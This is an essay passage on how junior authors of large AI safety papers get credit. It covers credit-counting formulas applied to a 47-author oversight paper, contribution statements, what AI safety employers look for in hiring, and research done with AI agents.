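Supervisors can watch a junior collaborator work, but most employers have to go by the published record. Some economists argue that as teams grow, a paper's quality reveals less about any one author, so universities and funders struggle to spot promising newcomers and end up backing established scientists instead.

Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, tested this "noisy signals" theory on people who earned US science doctorates between 1969 and 2004. They compared each person's later career with the average number of authors per paper in that person's field around graduation. One extra author in the field's average was associated with a 25% lower chance of a tenure-track post, a 28% lower chance of tenure and an 11% lower chance of federal research funding. For women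 and foreign-born scientists, the chance of a tenure-track post was a further 5 to 6% lower. This fits the theory, since evaluators who know little about someone may fall back on their prejudices.

The 25% figure describes the whole field, although Horizons' *The bigger your team, the worse your career chances* presents it as the effect of each extra author on a young researcher's own papers. Andalón and colleagues explain the difference with an exam graded on a curve. A student who works harder than the others gets a better grade, but if everyone works harder, the average grade stays the same. Similarly, having more co-authors tends to bring a scientist more citations and funding, even if large teams make life harder for newcomers as a group. This study therefore gives a fellow no reason to turn down a place on a 47-author paper.

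The study's setting also differs from AI safety. Average team size in its data rose only from 1.8 to 3.6 authors, and computer science was the one field where the share of academics with tenure grew between 1997 and 2013.

In 2022, the data company Clarivate stopped counting papers with more than 30 authors in its ranking of highly cited researchers, according to *At the credit crossroads*, an essay in The Transmitter on authorship in neuroscience. That rule would exclude the oversight paper by Bowman and colleagues but include the 30-author paper on faithfulness. Few junior researchers are candidates for such a ranking, but the essay also warns that long author lists can leave nobody with the recognition they deserve, and that trainees have the most to lose from badly designed fixes.

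Nobody has tested these arguments on AI safety papers, and the usual replies are also about science in general. Donna Ginther, one of Andalón's co-authors, told a reporter that the trouble with large teams is "not knowing who does what", at least for people who don't look carefully at contribution statements, which suggests that employers should read them. Kann, Dudy and McCarthy (2022), in *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research*, add that well-run large collaborations can greatly advance science and benefit everyone involved. The closest parallel in AI safety is the Anthropic researcher's comment that *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without research engineers. A junior engineer on that paper shares in a result that no small team could have produced, but an employer still has to find out what that engineer did.

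### Turning author order into numbers

Harmonic counting is one way to estimate the shares. It assumes contribution falls steadily along the author list, so the author in position *i* of *n* receives (1/*i*) divided by (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*). The oversight paper has 47 authors, which makes the sum in the second brackets about 4.44 and the first author's share 1/4.44, or 22.5%.

| Position | Author | Work described in the paper | Harmonic share |
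|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam Bowman | Led the project and did most of the experiments | 22.5% |
| 3 | Ethan Perez | Advised and developed a baseline technique | 7.5% |
| 7 | Kamilė Lukošiūtė | Contributed writing and reviewed transcripts | 3.2% |
| 8 | Amanda Askell | Models or infrastructure | 2.8% |
| 45 | Zac Hatfield-Dodds | Models or infrastructure | 0.5% |
| 47 | Jared Kaplan | Oversaw the project | 0.5% |

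Askell gets more than five times as much credit as Hatfield-Dodds only because of alphabetical order, although the contribution statement covers both in the same sentence. Kaplan, a core contributor, gets the least. Equal division would remove the effect of alphabetical order and give everyone 2.1%, but then Bowman would get no more than anyone else.

A reader who knows about the author blocks could do better by splitting the middle block's combined share, about 41%, equally among its 38 people, which gives each of them 1.1%. This puts Lukošiūtė clearly ahead of the middle block but still leaves Kaplan behind the block. It also requires opening the paper, and a reader who has done that might as well read the contribution statement.

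Khan and Tozal (2025), in *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science*, argue that equal division is unfair to the people who lead a paper, and that harmonic counting and similar formulas take too much credit from the first few authors. They propose dividing 1 by successive Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). The first two authors get a full credit each, the third gets half, and the eighth gets 1/21. They designed the scheme to give almost nothing to people who join a long author list without contributing much. On the oversight paper, it would give Kaplan about one three-billionth of a credit. Khan and Tozal want teams to list everyone in order of contribution, which would move active supervisors forward. Until teams do that, the formula undercredits active supervisors who are listed last by convention.

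### Tracing who wrote what

Another approach is to look for traces that authors leave in the text. Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that lets them define their own shorthand commands, called macros. People tend to reuse their macros from one paper to the next, so a macro can hint at who wrote a passage.

Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, collected 1.6 million LaTeX files from papers posted between 1991 and 2023. They listed the macros in each author's papers, then checked which ones appeared in a joint paper. In their worked example, a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner contains 8 of Huber's macros and 40 of Lindner's, so the method credits Huber with one sixth of the writing and Lindner with five sixths. Pei and colleagues could estimate contributions for about 731,000 papers.

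*Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025), a later version of the study, lists Yang and Pei as co-first authors, with Yang's name first. Pei was first on the earlier version.

First authors wrote the most, and contribution fell with each later position, though in large teams it rose again for the last author. First authors worked mostly on technical sections such as methods and results, and last authors on the introduction and discussion. Yang and colleagues worry that evaluators who see early-career researchers as the "muscle" of a project and their supervisors as its "brain" may make it harder for the juniors to build independent careers.

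These results don't independently confirm that author order reflects contribution, because Yang and colleagues use the decline itself as a sign that their method works. Better evidence for the method is that contribution declined steeply along the author list in computer science but stayed fairly flat in economics, where alphabetical order is common. Yang and colleagues also compared their estimates with published contribution statements from four journals. Of the people they identified as writers, 88% were credited with writing in the statements, but they identified only 69% of all the people credited with writing.

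The most direct check used editing histories from Overleaf, a website for writing LaTeX together, but covered only two papers and 14 author records. In the later version of the study, the correlation between estimated and actual editing is 0.50, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). In the earlier version, which used a different measure of correlation, it is 0.6 and significant at that level.

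None of this helps much with large AI safety papers. The analysis of author order covers only teams of up to eight, which includes about 96% of papers but none of the large Anthropic ones. The method also works worst for junior researchers. Someone writing a first paper has no earlier macros to match, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate such people's contributions and overestimate those of senior scholars with long publication histories. Macros also show only who did the writing, so an engineer who spent six months on the computing cluster would leave no trace of that work in the LaTeX file.

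### Should conferences require contribution statements?

Kann and colleagues want authors to tell readers who did what. Their paper is about how researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models came out of, waste their time. At ACL, one of the field's main conferences, the average paper had 2.25 authors in 2000 and 4.65 in 2021. When a paper has two authors, readers can usually assume that a student did the hands-on work and an adviser guided it, but they have to guess when there are more.

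They think that listing authors who contributed almost nothing devalues the work of middle authors who contributed a lot. This is a drawback of being as generous with authorship as Chris Olah recommends. But a team can still be that generous if it describes everyone's work, because readers can then see who did little.

Kann and colleagues therefore want NLP conferences to require contribution statements, a step they call easy and extremely effective. They also want teams to discuss roles and a possible author order at the start of every project. But they warn that the statements could understate work that doesn't appear in the final paper. This risk is especially high for junior researchers who run many experiments that fail.

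Solen and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in their 2026 study of visualization and human-computer interaction. They asked 21 researchers to list who had done what on a recent paper, first in their own words and then using the CRediT roles. Early-career researchers were particularly keen on contribution statements. One participant had written down their own contributions to argue for first authorship, and an assistant professor thought statements could expose supervisors who take credit for their students' work.

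Others doubted that statements would be accurate. People forget who did what by the end of a project, and students may feel they have to credit a supervisor with extra roles to stay on good terms. Participants also worried that readers would count roles instead of judging their importance, so someone who supplied only the central idea would look like a minor contributor. Some called the exercise a chore. Outside the study, senior researchers told Solen and colleagues that they had never read such statements.

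Most participants came through one of the authors' recent collaborators, and at least one researcher refused to take part because they objected to contribution statements. The study therefore shows the range of opinions better than how common each one is. Solen and colleagues recommend that conferences encourage but not require contribution statements, provide examples of them, and exempt them from page limits.

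For a paper with dozens of authors, the disagreement with Kann and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Solen and colleagues favour statements most where they are most useful, and readers can learn more from a statement about 47 people than from one about two. But a rule that only requires a statement wouldn't be enough, because the oversight paper would satisfy it with the single sentence that covers 38 of its authors.

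### What employers look at

Better contribution statements only help junior authors if the people hiring take them into account. Rieck writes that academic candidates are often judged by their positions on papers, whatever the contribution statements say, and that some universities recognise only first and last authors, including joint ones. Khan and Tozal report that many departments mainly consider papers whose first author is the candidate or one of the candidate's students.

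Convenience explains part of this. Publishers store CRediT roles in machine-readable form, but The Transmitter's essay points out that no common tool summarises them for one person across a career. A hiring committee would have to open every paper, whereas counting first authorships takes a minute. Anthropic's free-form statements would be even harder to summarise automatically.

In 2024, a MATS report on AI safety employers' hiring needs offered a similar shortcut for recognising a strong "iterator", its term for someone who runs experiments quickly and learns from them, with Ethan Perez as the main example. According to the report, if two postdocs have spent equal time in academia, the better iterator is the one with substantially more papers or code contributions, controlling for quality. Taken literally, this advice gives each of the oversight paper's 38 middle authors as much credit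 as Bowman. Controlling for quality doesn't fix that, because all 47 authors share the same paper. Code contributions are more specific to each person, but outsiders can't see them when the code is private.

More recent evidence suggests that safety employers prefer to hear from someone who has worked with the candidate. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Their strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate themselves, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had, and both counted for more than publications. The interviewees put little weight on ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant", but a lot on evaluations from safety researchers whose standards they knew.

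A good reference is the best answer to the worry about long author lists, because it can describe exactly what someone did on a 47-author paper. But it isn't legible credit, since the employer has to ask for it, and it depends on having a mentor who paid attention and whom employers trust. Ginther warns young researchers that they may not get a famous scientist's attention in a crowded lab. MATS Research has an interest in the result, because its fellowship provides such mentors. It presents the findings as impressions from interviews, not as a quantitative study.

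Even close observation has limits. Some of the organisations told MATS Research that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. They suggested that mentors give each fellow a structured evaluation at the end, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. If fellows could publish these, the evaluations would do some of what contribution statements are meant to do, but mentors might write them less frankly.

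Publications still matter to employers who don't know a candidate. Respondents in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well, urged applicants to publish projects, blog posts and tools, because employers need to see that applicants can do the work. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports demand for people who can lead work independently and can show it through either years of experience or a few impressive projects. A middle position in a long author list is weak evidence of that independence, and a candidate's own small project may be stronger evidence even if far fewer people read it.

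Some employers also test candidates directly. METR, which evaluates AI models, says its hiring process may include coding tests, take-home tasks, technical interviews and in-person work trials. Candidates who reach these stages can show what they can do, regardless of their place in an author list.

### When AI agents do the work

Since 2026, evaluators have also had to ask how much of the work on a paper its human authors did. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine learning researcher Raffel (March 2026) described giving an experiment to one of Google's smaller models. The model wrote the code, fixed the bugs and launched the runs in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. The same job would have taken Raffel or a student a day or two.

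Raffel recalls a successful junior researcher who felt less clever than everyone else and decided to get very good at running experiments quickly. He thinks anyone who can prompt a model now has that skill. Prospective students have begun sending him draft papers for which he suspects a model came up with the idea, ran the experiments, and wrote the code and text. Even sole authorship of such a paper is poor evidence of ability. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, Lemire (2026) sees the same problem in mathematics, where someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good PhD thesis in a few weeks.

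The people MATS Research interviewed said senior engineers got much more out of AI agents than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to work on. Contribution statements are poorly suited to showing judgement, because "ran the experiments" could describe someone who caught an agent's subtle mistake or someone who never checked for one.

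When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, the technical paper named only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, argued that the whole company had achieved the result and that it would be wrong to single out the people who happened to be at the end of the process. Bowman and colleagues had the same concern about the people who built their model, but responded by naming all of them. In the blog post *Authorship in the AI Age*, the computer scientist Fortnow (2026) agreed with Bubeck about not singling people out, but thought a published version of the OpenAI paper should list everyone who had worked on the model.

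Fortnow would treat a model as a tool once the public can use it, so its builders would no longer need to be listed as authors on papers that rely on it. This rule would give much the same result that Bowman's team reached for the oversight paper, since the model was unpublished. On safety papers that use released models, it would shorten author lists, so junior researchers would be listed among fewer names.

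Statements about AI use have the same weakness as statements about people's contributions. A later post, *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), predicts that once departments judge candidates by such disclosures, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Reference letters may not help either, since many now seem to be AI-generated. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research and what part they played in it, though he suspects computer science departments would be uneasy with this.

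Fortnow also recommends guidelines from a group of professors in theoretical computer science. Under these, hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. That would suit junior authors of long safety papers. Someone covered only by a catch-all sentence in the contribution statement could still explain the tool they built and why the first version failed. But they would need to get an interview first, and committees that choose whom to interview by counting first authorships may not invite them.
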